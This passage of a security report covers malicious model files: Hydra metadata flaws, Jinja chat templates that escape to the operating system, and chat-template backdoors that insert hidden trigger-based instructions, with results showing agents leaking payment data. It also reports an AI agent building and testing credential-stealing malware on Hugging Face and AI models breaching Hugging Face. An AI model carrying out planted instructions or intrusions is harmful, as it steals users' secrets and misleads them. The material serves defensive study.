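| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM: server start-up | None | From 0.10.1, before 0.14.0 |
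| CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM: Nemotron and Kimi K2.5 files | The model uses one of those files | From 0.10.1, before 0.18.0 |

### Libraries that build objects from metadata

Some libraries can run other people's code when loading a model, without the user's consent, because their developers did not realise this was possible. In January 2026, Unit 42 described this problem in three research libraries: Nvidia's NeMo; Salesforce's Uni2TS, a forecasting library; and FlexTok, an image-processing library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL.

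All three libraries used Hydra, a configuration tool that Meta maintains. Hydra has a function that takes a name and some inputs from a settings file and builds the corresponding object. The libraries' developers used it to build parts of a model from their own classes. But the function accepts the name of anything Python can call, including functions that run operating-system commands, so a text file could be as dangerous as a pickle file.

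Uni2TS and FlexTok worked only with safetensors, but this did not protect them. Uni2TS read the dangerous settings from config.json. FlexTok could also read them from the safetensors file, which can hold a short block of descriptive text beside the weights. Safetensors never runs that text, but FlexTok passed it to Hydra. NeMo stores its settings and weights in one archive. PyTorch's restricted loader would normally have stopped a malicious pickle file inside that archive, but it did not affect what NeMo did with the settings.

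Palo Alto Networks reported the flaws to the developers in April 2025, and all three libraries now allow only approved classes. FlexTok's developers changed their code in June 2025. Salesforce released its fix on 31 July and later issued CVE-2026-22584. Nvidia fixed its flaw, CVE-2025-23304, in NeMo 2.3.2, which now checks both a name and the object it refers to. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, reported another NeMo flaw, CVE-2025-33236, that lets a malicious model run code when a user imports it.

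By December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that used the three flaws it identified, although the one in NeMo had existed since at least 2020 and more than 700 models on Hugging Face use NeMo's format. Other libraries may have similar flaws. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on the hub depend on, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Hydra is dangerous only when a library gives it settings from an untrusted file, so these libraries are not necessarily all vulnerable. Users are unlikely to notice such a file. Unit 42 found that Hugging Face did not make this metadata easy to see and did not flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe.

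### The agent that robbed itself

According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production environment in July 2026, starting with a malicious dataset that the hub's own systems processed. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models. Four months after the breach, an agent tried to attack people who load models from the hub.

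On 24 November, a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. The files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. JFrog reported the campaign the same day in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the findings in detail.

The uploader had prepared three ways to start the program. The `auto_map` entry in config.json pointed to malicious Python files, which would run before the library read any weights. Two pickle files contained the same program. The chat template contained instructions meant to escape from the sandbox in which Transformers renders templates.

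Once running, the program collected the settings of the server process, where operators often store passwords and access keys. It also looked for credentials for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, and recorded details of the machine and its graphics cards. It then saved the results as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Blocking connections to unknown addresses might not have stopped this, because a server that downloads models needs access to Hugging Face.

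The program first stole data from the machine that had created it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent loaded the model as a test, and the program sent the agent's own secrets to Hugging Face, including its OpenAI key, database password and task list.

JFrog traced the model through this leaked data, which came from a task in ARTEX, a hacking tool that was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* describes ARTEX as a combination of AI agents and reconnaissance tools, and reports that researchers had found over 1,400 exposed copies. The leaked data also showed that the same operation was running a phishing server and a network of relays through home internet connections. JFrog has high confidence that the agent built, uploaded and tested the model, but could not identify the person directing the agent, so it is unclear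 how much of the plan was the agent's own.

After the leak, the agent uploaded nine malformed repositories to see how a tokenizer loader would handle them. Five hours after the first model, the same account, now renamed, published a fake Mistral model with no weights. It searched for the folders and database settings of what looked like one particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face showed no warning on it, and pickle scanning could not have helped because the model contained no pickle file.

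Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data stolen from real victims where the program was supposed to upload it. This is good evidence that the attack failed, though a machine that ran the program but blocked the upload would have left no trace there.

Current software with default settings would have stopped all three routes in the fake Llama model:

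- **Configuration:** Transformers does not run the repository's Python files unless the user turns on `trust_remote_code`.
- **Pickle:** PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, rejects these files.
- **Chat template:** The Transformers sandbox blocks the escape that the agent tried. Inference servers that use ordinary Jinja lack this protection.

The danger was therefore greatest for people who had switched off a protection or were using older or less secure software. ThreatRoundup advises users to read a repository's Python files before agreeing to run them and to pin the version they read. It also recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but not write to it, which would have stopped this program from sending out what it stole. Pluto Security recommends loading every model, whatever the settings, in an isolated process with no production passwords or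 outgoing network access. This takes more work than changing a setting, but it also limits the damage from undiscovered flaws.

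## Chat templates that run code on the host

The template in the fake Llama model could not run code in Transformers, because that library renders templates in a sandbox. Some inference engines have rendered templates without a sandbox, so a template could run commands on the user's computer as soon as someone sent the model a message.

### How a template reaches the operating system

Jinja is a small programming language for producing text, and Python developers mostly use it for web pages. For example, a developer can write an order confirmation template with a gap for the customer's name and a loop that lists the items, and the program fills it in for each customer. Customers supply data but don't write the template, so Jinja's ordinary renderer puts few limits on what a template can do.

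Chat templates come from whoever uploaded the model, so an engine that reads its template from the model file lets an outsider choose the template code it runs. Web developers call this flaw server-side template injection. On a website, the attacker has to find a mistake that lets their text into the template, but here the uploader has that access by design.

An unrestricted Jinja template can run other programs through the Python objects it works with, even though Jinja has no command for doing so. When a template refers to the content of a message, Jinja looks up that part of a Python object. The object also has internal parts that link it to its type, its type to other types, and those types eventually to the modules and built-in functions of the running program. The template can follow these links from almost any value, even a piece of text, until it reaches a function that runs operating-system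 commands, and then call that function.

### What a sandbox removes

Jinja also has a sandboxed renderer that checks each lookup and function call while the template runs. According to *Sandbox*, a page in Jinja's older documentation, this renderer blocks access to unsafe attributes (the named parts of an object) and methods (the functions attached to it). If a template tries to use one, rendering stops with a security error. A stricter version also prevents templates from changing the lists and tables they receive. These restrictions barely affect legitimate chat templates, which mainly read messages, test conditions and join pieces of text.

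The security error can also serve as a warning. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* suggests extracting the template from a GGUF file and rendering it once in the sandbox to see whether an error appears. This check is useful but covers only the parts of the template that run during the test, so the engine still needs a sandbox for every later conversation.

### Why C++ engines avoid the problem

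A renderer written in C++ has no Python objects, so a template can't follow links between them. llama.cpp, GPT4All, Jan and Docker Model Runner have used one such renderer, Minja. Its developer, ochafik, explains in *minja.hpp* that Minja takes a template and plain data and returns text, without opening files or using the web. It has about 2,500 lines of code and supports only the parts of Jinja that major models' templates need.

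Llama.cpp now has its own template engine, also written in C++. The engine's documentation lists the only kinds of value a template can handle: whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, text, lists, tables and two kinds of empty value. None of these gives a template access to the operating system.

C++ programs have other weaknesses, because a programming error can let unusual input corrupt memory. ochafik warns that a malicious template might exploit a bug in Minja to steal users' conversations, and that the project has done only limited fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of odd input to find errors). An attacker would have to find such a bug first, whereas an unrestricted Python renderer lets templates reach the operating system even when it works as intended.

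### The 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python

The best-known case is CVE-2024-34359, also called Llama Drama, which became public in May 2024. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) credits the researcher Patrick Peng with discovering it.

The flaw was in llama-cpp-python, which used llama.cpp to run the model but rendered chat templates itself, with Jinja's unrestricted renderer. OSV's *GHSA-56xg-wfcc-g829* (2024) reproduces the relevant code. When the package loaded a GGUF file, it looked for a template in the metadata. If it recognised a common template, it used its own built-in formatting. Otherwise it prepared the file's template and ran it whenever the user sent a message.

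An affected user therefore only had to load the model and chat with it to trigger the attack. In Peng's demonstration, a small Qwen model with an altered template created an empty file on the computer when someone asked it about the meaning of life. A real attacker could have run any command the user had permission to run. Users who had chosen a chat format themselves were safe, because the package then ignored the template in the file.

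The code that OSV reproduces prepares the template when the model is loaded but runs it only during the chat. A tester who loaded the model on an isolated machine and never sent a message would therefore have missed the attack. Palo Alto Networks, however, describes the template's code as running when the model is loaded, and Fogel also places the danger there.

OSV gives the flaw a severity of 9.6 out of 10, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024) gives 9.7. It affected versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71, and version 0.2.72 fixed it.

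Over 6,000 models were potentially affected, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability reported in llama-cpp-python can lead to remote code execution*. The flaw was in the package, and a model without malicious code was harmless even when run with a vulnerable version. The figure gives a rough idea of how many models people might have run with the package, not how many contained an attack.

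There is little evidence that criminals have used the flaw. It is not on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. OpenCVE lists an estimated 61.8% chance of attempted exploitation within a month, which is high, but the estimate comes from a statistical model, and the public demonstration may have raised it.

### The same mistake in SGLang

Almost two years later, on 20 April 2026, CERT/CC published a notice about the same flaw in another engine, SGLang (CVE-2026-5760). The researcher Stuart Beck had found that SGLang's reranking service, which sorts documents by how well they match a query, rendered templates from model files without a sandbox. Search systems often use a language model for reranking.

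The attack began when an operator loaded a malicious GGUF file, but the attacker's code ran only when someone sent a reranking request and SGLang rendered the template. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the template also had to contain a phrase associated with Qwen3's reranking models, because SGLang used the unsafe code only for those. An operator who used SGLang only for chat could have had the malicious file on the server without triggering this flaw.

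The Hacker News reports a severity of 9.8. That score fairly reflects the damage, since the attacker's code ran with all the permissions of the SGLang service, but the attacker still had to persuade an operator to load the file. GCVE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, from the day the flaw became public. CISA recorded a working demonstration but no attacks.

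SGLang's maintainers did not respond to CERT/CC before publication, so operators learned of the flaw when no fix was available. CERT/CC recommended switching to Jinja's stricter sandbox. SGLang listed a fix in the release notes for version 0.5.11 and recorded it as the first contribution from an account named "ccullen-cert". Christopher Cullen wrote CERT/CC's notice, so CERT/CC apparently wrote the fix as well as coordinating the report. The notice, last updated on 27 April, still mentions no patch.

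### Templates that make a server hang

The Hacker News groups the SGLang flaw with CVE-2025-61620 in vLLM, but the vLLM flaw could be exploited without a malicious model file. vLLM's server let callers send their own template, or extra settings for the existing one, with a request. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-61620* explains that a malicious template could make Jinja loop or call itself until the server ran out of processing power or memory. The server then froze or crashed, but it did not run the attacker's commands.

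Red Hat rated the flaw moderate because the attacker needed a login or some other way to send templates to the server. According to Kodem Security's *CVE-2025-61620*, the flaw affected versions from 0.5.1 until version 0.11.0 fixed it.

A related flaw became public in November 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025) describes how vLLM used the template settings in a request before checking them properly. Certain settings could block the server for long periods and delay everyone else's requests. According to vLLM's advisory, the flaw affects versions from 0.5.5 until the fix in 0.11.1.

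Llama.cpp has had a milder problem of this kind. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18581 llama.cpp* (2026), dated 3 August, describes a flaw in the part of llama.cpp's C++ engine that reads templates. An attacker with local access to the machine can crash the program with certain malformed input, which triggers an internal check. This fits the expectation that C++ engines fail differently from Python ones. Red Hat's entry, last changed on 25 August, lists no fixed version.

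| CVE number | Program | Where the harmful input comes from | Effect | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-34359 | llama-cpp-python | Template in the model file | Runs the attacker's code | 0.2.72 |
| CVE-2025-61620 | vLLM | Template or settings in a request | Server freezes or crashes | 0.11.0 |
| CVE-2025-62426 | vLLM | Template settings in a request | Server stops answering for long periods | 0.11.1 |
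| CVE-2026-5760 | SGLang | Template in the model file | Runs the attacker's code | 0.5.11 |
| CVE-2026-18581 | llama.cpp | Malformed template text, with local access | Program crashes | No version listed by 25 August 2026 |

### The risk depends on the file and the engine together

A GGUF file with a template like Peng's has different effects in different programs. In llama.cpp, the template can't reach the operating system. In llama-cpp-python 0.2.71, it runs the attacker's command after the user's first message, even though llama.cpp still does the model's calculations. In a renderer with Jinja's sandbox, it produces an error.

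A scanner can therefore detect that a template tries to escape, which is good reason to delete the file, but it can't determine whether the attempt would succeed, because that depends on the user's software. An organisation that tests a model in one engine and deploys it in another hasn't tested the combination it will run. Many users also don't know which renderer they have, because it is part of a desktop application or a larger server program.

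Updating the engine protects the user against every template that relies on the patched flaw, including templates that no scanner has seen. Malicious pickle files are harder to deal with, because a restricted pickle loader also rejects some legitimate models.

The mistake probably recurs because Jinja's default renderer is unrestricted, and developers have to choose the sandboxed one deliberately. Harmless templates work in both, so routine tests don't reveal the wrong choice. SGLang's case also shows that one overlooked feature is enough to let a malicious template run code on the host.

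OpenAI's models used two flaws to break into the model hub Hugging Face in July 2026, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. One was a template injection flaw in the handling of dataset settings, not in a chat template.

### What a sandbox leaves untouched

A working sandbox closes the direct route from a template to the operating system, but Jinja's documentation warns that "the sandbox alone is not a solution for perfect security". Nvidia's documentation for its Data Designer tool lists four past escapes from Jinja's sandbox, with CVE numbers from 2016, 2019, 2024 and 2025. An engine with an old copy of Jinja may therefore have a sandbox that attackers already know how to escape.

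The program around the sandbox can also weaken it. Engines often give templates extra functions, such as one that stops with an error message when a conversation has the wrong form. If one of these functions can do something dangerous, the template can call it without escaping the sandbox.

Data Designer reduces both risks by limiting what templates can use. Before rendering, it converts a template's inputs into plain data, such as text and lists, so that the template can't access complex Python objects. It also rejects any template that uses a filter (a built-in operation on a value) outside a short approved list. Chat templates could work under similar rules, since a conversation is already mostly text, but too short a list of approved filters would break some legitimate models.

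This kind of sandbox can't prevent a server from hanging, because a short template can produce an enormous amount of text using only permitted operations. Jinja's developers therefore recommend limits on processing time and memory. Operators who let callers send templates need these limits most. A model file that froze the server would do less harm, because the operator would soon notice and remove the file.

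The sandbox also doesn't check the text that the template produces. A user can type a message that imitates the markers around a system message or a tool's result, and ochafik warns that most models are likely to be fooled. To prevent this, llama.cpp's newer engine tracks which parts of the text came from the user, but that doesn't help when the template itself is malicious. Fogel's attack doesn't need to escape a sandbox, because its chat template only adds hidden instructions to the conversation.

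## Chat templates that add hidden instructions for the model

A chat template runs each time someone sends a message, so an attacker can add a few lines to it that search the conversation for a particular phrase and insert an extra instruction when the phrase appears. The user sees only their question and the answer.

Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, published this method in July 2025 with a demonstration on Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. The altered model told jokes and answered general questions as usual, but when a user asked for a web page, it put a malicious script in the code. The model's weights were unchanged.

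Phi-4-mini needs a custom template to call tools, so an unusual template in its file raises little suspicion. For this reason, Fogel considers models with tool calling, reasoning, or image and audio features the most exposed. Simpler models often run with a template built into the engine, and the one in the file then has no effect.

Users could not reliably check a model's templates on its Hugging Face page. Each GGUF file in a repository has its own template, but the page displayed only the one from the first file. Fogel reported this in June 2025. Hugging Face replied that it was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. The makers of LM Studio, a desktop program for running local models, said that users are responsible for choosing models they trust.

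Fogel joined researchers at Fujitsu for a larger study because a demonstration on one model doesn't show how widely a method works. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 18 models, and a later version adds experiments with agents. Pillar sells a product that detects altered templates, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but the researchers have published their code and results, so others can repeat the tests.

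### The two cases

The altered template behaves in one of two ways, depending on the conversation:

> T′(m) = T(m), if τ ∉ m
>
> T′(m) = T(m ⊕ p), if τ ∈ m

Here m is the conversation, meaning all the messages from the user and the application. T is the developer's template, which turns m into the text for the model, and T′ is the attacker's version. The trigger is τ (tau), and ∈ and ∉ mean "appears in" and "does not appear in". The hidden instruction is p, and ⊕ means inserting it into the conversation at a place the attacker chooses.

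In the first case, the two templates give the model byte-for-byte identical text, so a tester could run thousands of benchmark questions without noticing anything. A backdoor in the weights can rarely match this, because changing the weights usually affects ordinary answers a little too.

Fogel and colleagues used triggers of four to six words that could plausibly occur in an ordinary request. Since the attacker has no contact with the victim, the attack depends on the victim using the trigger by chance. A very rare phrase would be harder to discover but would almost never set off the attack.

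Anyone who compares the file with the developer's template can easily see the change, although it adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds. But according to the summary of a November talk on the attack, published by OWASP (2026), a non-profit organisation for software security, almost no one inspects templates in practice.

### Where the instruction goes

The attacker usually puts the hidden instruction in the system message, where a service's operator normally sets the rules. Developers train many models to rank instructions by source. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) defines the order as system, user, earlier conversation, then tool output. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) explains that the ranking is meant to keep an operator's safety rules in force even when a user's request conflicts with them. This training protects against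 malicious users and web pages, but it helps a malicious template because the attacker's instruction arrives in the most trusted position.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models with conflicting system and user instructions and found that some tended to follow the user. Llama-3.1-8B was one of these, yet it was also among the models that the altered templates affected badly. This is probably because users don't know about the hidden instruction, so they rarely write anything that contradicts it.

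Some templates have no place for a system message. There, Fogel and colleagues put the instruction just before the user's own text.

### Wrong answers and planted links

The 18 models came from seven families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Phi, GPT-OSS and Aya Expanse) and had between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. The researchers ran each one under four conditions:

- the original template, without the trigger;
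- the original template, with the trigger;
- the altered template, without the trigger;
- the altered template, with the trigger.

The second condition rules out the possibility that the trigger phrase alone confused the model, and the third rules out the possibility that the altered template did damage all the time. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports a total of about 72,000 queries.

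In one experiment, the hidden instruction was to give believable but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 0.896 with the original template to 0.148 with the altered template and the trigger. The altered template or the trigger alone changed accuracy by an average of only 0.017. With both, Llama-3.1-70B answered about 0.2% of the questions correctly, down from its normal 97%.

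The wrong answers were phrased like correct ones and expressed no doubt. For example, Llama-3.1-8B named Sydney as the capital of Australia and said that Nikola Tesla moved to the United States in 1881, when the correct year is 1884. People who ask such questions usually don't know the answers, so they are unlikely to notice the errors.

In the other experiment, Fogel and colleagues tried to make the models include a link of the attacker's choice. The average success rate was about 0.90 for a visible link, 0.81 for a link in a part of the answer that readers don't normally see, and 0.67 for an encoded link. No model produced the link under any of the other three conditions.

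The figure for encoded links is the least certain. Every model's rate was a multiple of 0.2, which would be unlikely if its 100 queries were independent tests, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the published margins of error.

The researchers repeated the experiments with three of the models in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Accuracy under attack stayed between 0.020 and 0.098 for every combination of model and engine. The link rates varied somewhat more, for example from 0.545 in Ollama to 0.670 in vLLM for Llama-3.1-8B. The attack works in all four engines because it uses only conditions and text insertion, which every engine has to support.

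### Agents that act on the hidden instruction

A user may still question a bad answer from a chatbot under attack, but an agent may carry out the attacker's instruction before anyone reads its output. Fogel and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model completes tasks with simulated banking, office, Slack and travel tools. A program checks whether the model also did what the attacker wanted.

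Across 3,868 episodes, the attack's success rate was 60.9% for Mistral-8B, 68.9% for GPT-OSS-20B and 19.2% for Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. The agents usually completed fewer of the user's tasks under attack, but not always. In the Slack tasks, GPT-OSS-20B carried out the attacker's goal in 86.8% of episodes and still completed 65.9% of the user's tasks, more than with the original template. A user who judged the agent by its results could easily have missed the attack.

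AgentDojo results are noisy. Without the trigger, the altered template produces the same text as the original, yet the share of tasks completed still differed by up to 7.4 percentage points, and by 19.1 points in one group of tasks. The main results are far too large to be explained by this noise, but small differences between models or tasks mean little.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the success rate for Mistral-8B rose from 0.035 without the trigger to 0.830 with it. The other two models were much less affected. GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.335, but its rate was already 0.172 with the original template and no trigger, so the attack accounts for only about half of that figure. Qwen3-8B reached 0.158, compared with 0.062 with no attack. GPT-OSS-20B was the most vulnerable model on the first benchmark but far less vulnerable than Mistral-8B on this one, so neither benchmark gives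 a general ranking of the models.

Two case studies used complete agents. In one, a shopping agent running Qwen3-14B bought items in a mock online shop, and the researchers' server received all six payment fields, including the card number and security code. The checkout page contained the trigger, so the user did not have to type anything unusual. The shop and server ran on the researchers' own machine, and the card details were test data. In three further trials where the agent only researched a product and never reached the checkout, it sent nothing.

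The other case used OpenHands, a coding agent, with the model CodeScout-14B. The agent wrote a web page that contained the attacker's script. The script sent out an access token for the developer's code editor and session data from an analytics service.

These case studies show that the attack can work in a realistic setting. The researchers ran four trials of the checkout attack and five of the coding attack, too few to give more than a very rough idea of how often it works. An attack that works half the time would still succeed in all four trials one time in 16.

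### Why injection filters miss it

Most defences against prompt injection are designed for malicious text that comes from outside, in a user's message, a web page or a tool's result. A filter between the application and the inference engine checks those texts before the engine runs the template. The template then adds the hidden instruction, and the finished prompt is not checked unless the engine has its own filter.

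A filter on the model's answers is more likely to work, since it could block a link to an unknown site, for instance. But it could catch a false date only if it had the correct one to compare against, and an agent may act before it writes a final answer for the filter to check.

Agent Security Bench includes three defences that change the prompt instead of filtering it. One puts separators around the user's request to show the model where it begins and ends. Another repeats the user's task after each tool result. Both help the model distinguish the user's wishes from foreign text, but the hidden instruction is in the system message, where foreign text isn't supposed to be. For Mistral-8B, these two defences lowered the attack's success rate only from 0.830 to 0.787 and 0.820, and both reductions are within the margin of error.

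The remaining defence is an instruction to the model to disregard any command except the user's. It lowered the attack's success rate to 0.362 but also reduced the agent's useful work to zero, probably because an agent needs its system message, which explains the tools and how to use them. The model cannot distinguish the operator's lines in that message from the attacker's, so a warning strong enough to make it disregard the attacker's lines can make it disregard the operator's too. The defence had no measurable effect on the attack for Qwen3-8B.

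### BadTemplate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with a different design, *BadTemplate*. It puts an instruction in the system message of every conversation, telling the model to give a certain answer whenever a text contains the trigger. The model therefore has to detect the trigger itself, whereas Fogel's template checks for the trigger and adds its instruction only if the trigger is present.

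This makes BadTemplate easier to build. It also makes the attack easier to notice, because the model's input always differs from the original, which can change its normal behaviour. That behaviour mostly stayed the same, but when Mistral-Small classified text messages as spam or legitimate, its accuracy on messages without the trigger fell from 77% to 52%, which is close to guessing.

The experiments used five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or what kind of product a customer is reviewing. An attack succeeded if the model chose the attacker's category. The trigger was either a single word or a whole sentence. The researchers tested six open models directly. They treated three others as closed because they could not change those models' templates, and imitated the attack by writing the instruction into the system prompt.

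The table averages the published success rates over the five tasks. Some successes are due to chance, because a model that ignored the instruction and classified the texts correctly would still sometimes choose the attacker's category.

| Model | Single-word trigger | Sentence trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 29.8% | 29.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 55.3% | 52.4% |
| Mistral-Small | 59.9% | 62.0% |
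| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.0% | 68.1% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 83.1% | 83.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.8% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini (imitated) | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (imitated) | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (imitated) | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Some failures are not visible in the averages. On the product reviews, Mistral-Small chose the attacker's category no more often than chance with the single-word trigger and less often than chance with the sentence trigger. Even Llama-3.1-70B, which almost always followed the instruction on three tasks, scored only 35.6% and 13.3% on the reviews. Wang and colleagues suggest that weaker models lose track of the instruction in longer texts.

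In a test on Llama-3.1-70B, they also moved the instruction from the system message to the user's message, where it worked less well on all five tasks. This is the most direct evidence that the instruction's position matters, although it comes from one model.

The researchers asked GPT-4o to judge 40 altered templates, five times each. It flagged only five of them in any attempt, though it raised no false alarms on clean templates. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models might do better. The altered files in both studies also passed Hugging Face's scans.

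### Are better instruction-followers more exposed?

Both groups suggest that the attack will work better as models improve. A hidden instruction in the system message looks like a legitimate one to the model, so a model that follows instructions more reliably should also follow hidden ones more reliably. Fogel and colleagues say that they have not shown cause and effect.

Their results within the older model families fit the idea well:

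| Model | Accuracy, original template | Accuracy under attack | Visible-link success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.718 | 0.192 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.916 | 0.102 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.960 | 0.072 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.972 | 0.002 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.904 | 0.172 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.922 | 0.098 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.904 | 0.020 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.900 | 0.676 | 1.00 |
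| Qwen3-8B | 0.928 | 0.296 | 1.00 |

The larger Llama and Qwen2.5 models obeyed the hidden instruction more often than the smaller ones. Qwen3-4B was an exception. Although it is newer than Qwen2.5, it still answered two thirds of the questions correctly under attack. It added the visible link every time, so it wasn't simply worse at following hidden instructions. It may have resisted stating falsehoods in particular, but the study didn't test this.

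Fogel and colleagues also compared the link results with scores on *SORRY-Bench* (2024), but this comparison is weak. It covers five models, all with high or very high scores, so it has no low-scoring model for contrast. SORRY-Bench also measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is a different skill from following instructions.

BadTemplate's results are also mixed. The three imitated models are the strongest of the nine and were the most exposed. But among the six open models, DeepSeek-7B obeyed the attacker more often than Llama-3.1-8B, which was better at all five tasks. With the sentence trigger, DeepSeek-7B also obeyed more often than Llama-3.1-70B. The instruction in these tests was only an odd rule for sorting texts, which a capable model has little reason to refuse. It might respond differently to an instruction to steal a card number.

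The clearest exception is Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo, with a success rate of 0.192, while the other two models exceeded 0.6. Qwen3 writes out its reasoning before it acts. Fogel and colleagues examined its failed episodes and found that few were refusals. In about 46%, the model's reasoning covered the user's task but not the hidden instruction. In another 28% it ran out of space while still reasoning, and in 15% it attempted the hidden instruction but got the attacker's account number wrong.

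The paper concludes that Qwen3's low rate is a side effect of how the model works, not a safety property. This is only partly convincing, because even if all the episodes with cut-off reasoning or a wrong account number had succeeded, the rate would have been about 0.54, still below the other two models' rates. The rest of the gap comes mainly from episodes in which reasoning kept the model on the user's task. However, the comparison isn't quite fair, because Qwen3's hidden instruction left more of the work to the model than those for Mistral-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did.

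Researchers have studied the same question for ordinary prompt injection, using more models. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) supports the claim, since the best instruction-follower of three Llama models without special defences was the easiest to attack. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) found that larger Gemma 3 models were generally more vulnerable, but found no steady trend for Qwen3. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks on Qwen2.5 succeeded 47.0% of the time at 7 billion weights and 42.5% at 14 billion.

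*INFUSE* (2026) found that attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs on GPT-5 and 12.6% on the later GPT-5.4. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) drew on a large public competition to conclude that robustness depends more on a model's family and training than on its capability. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that models generally resisted injection better when they could reason for longer, which fits the Qwen3 result.

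These studies can't answer the question for templates, because the instruction is in a different position. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes following an instruction from choosing the right one when two conflict. A model that has learned to choose well should ignore a command in a web page and obey one in the system message. The same training could therefore make it less vulnerable to malicious web pages but more vulnerable to malicious templates.

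All 18 models in the main study came out in 2025 or earlier, and the agent benchmarks used models of only 8 to 20 billion weights. A model needs some skill to carry out a hidden instruction, which explains why the smallest Llama did so badly at adding links. Beyond that minimum, the evidence doesn't show that every improvement in instruction-following increases the risk. Nobody has yet published a comparison of versions of a current open-weight model that differ only in their instruction-following training.

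### Templates as a place for safety rules

An operator can also use a chat template to make a model safer. Fogel and colleagues wrote a template that removes anything in the user's message resembling the markers for a system message or another speaker, then labels the remaining text as untrusted. This stops users from posing as the operator without relying on the model's judgement.

The researchers tested this template with a short system prompt that told the model to refuse dangerous requests. They gave 100 malicious prompts and 100 harmless questions to each of seven models, one from each family. The combination raised the average refusal rate for malicious prompts by 12.5 percentage points, from roughly 61% to 73%. The system prompt alone added about 6 points and the template alone about 8.

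The benefit varied between models. Mistral-8B gained nothing from the template alone, but its refusal rate rose from 29% to 46% with the template and system prompt together. Llama-3.1-70B refused 73% of prompts with only the system prompt and 63% with both. Each test used 100 prompts, so a difference of ten points could be due to chance, and the average over the seven models is more reliable than the result for any one model.

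Only one harmless question in the experiment was refused when both measures were on. But the harmless questions were simple factual ones that gave a model no reason to refuse. A harder test would include requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. This matters because a safety prompt can make a model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts mainly change how readily a model refuses, and have less effect on how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones.

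A protective template also works only while the operator controls it. A redistributor can remove it as easily as add a hidden instruction, and the user wouldn't notice either change in normal use. An operator who relies on one should keep a separate copy and configure the engine to use it instead of the template in the downloaded file. This would also disable a malicious template in the file, provided the operator's copy came from a trustworthy source.

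## Poisoned templates found on public hubs

Researchers have searched Hugging Face for malicious chat templates on a large scale at least twice. Splunk found none in January 2026. In November, a scan of the whole site found five malicious models from two accounts, with templates designed to make a user or an AI agent run a command.

### Splunk's survey

Researchers at Splunk, which sells software for searching machine data, began their survey after reading Fogel's 2025 report. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* reported that Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models in January, with about 219,000 model files from more than 2,500 accounts. Nearly all the models had a template.

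Splunk's program fetched only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, enough to read the metadata. After removing duplicates and formatting noise, the researchers had about 1,200 distinct records. They compared these further and narrowed them to roughly 50 templates for a person to read.

Their main warning sign was a mismatch, where the file's template contains instructions missing from the template on the repository's page. They found mismatches, but these generally had innocent explanations, such as an uploader adapting the template to a different program. Five other entries contained instructions for calling tools and followed a documented format. An unusual entry that sets how a reply begins came from a well-known group that converts models in bulk. Hodgkinson concluded that template poisoning was a "plausible but currently unexploited risk".

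This is fairly good evidence that crude attacks were rare in January, but it is weaker evidence about careful ones. An attacker who alters every file in a repository creates no mismatch, because Hugging Face's page takes its template from the first file. Splunk's researchers also read few templates closely. Three months later, Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates, and about eight times as many GGUF files as Splunk had listed. A program that reads only the start of a file also misses anything hidden at the end, where one of the November attackers put a trojan.

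### Malspark's scan

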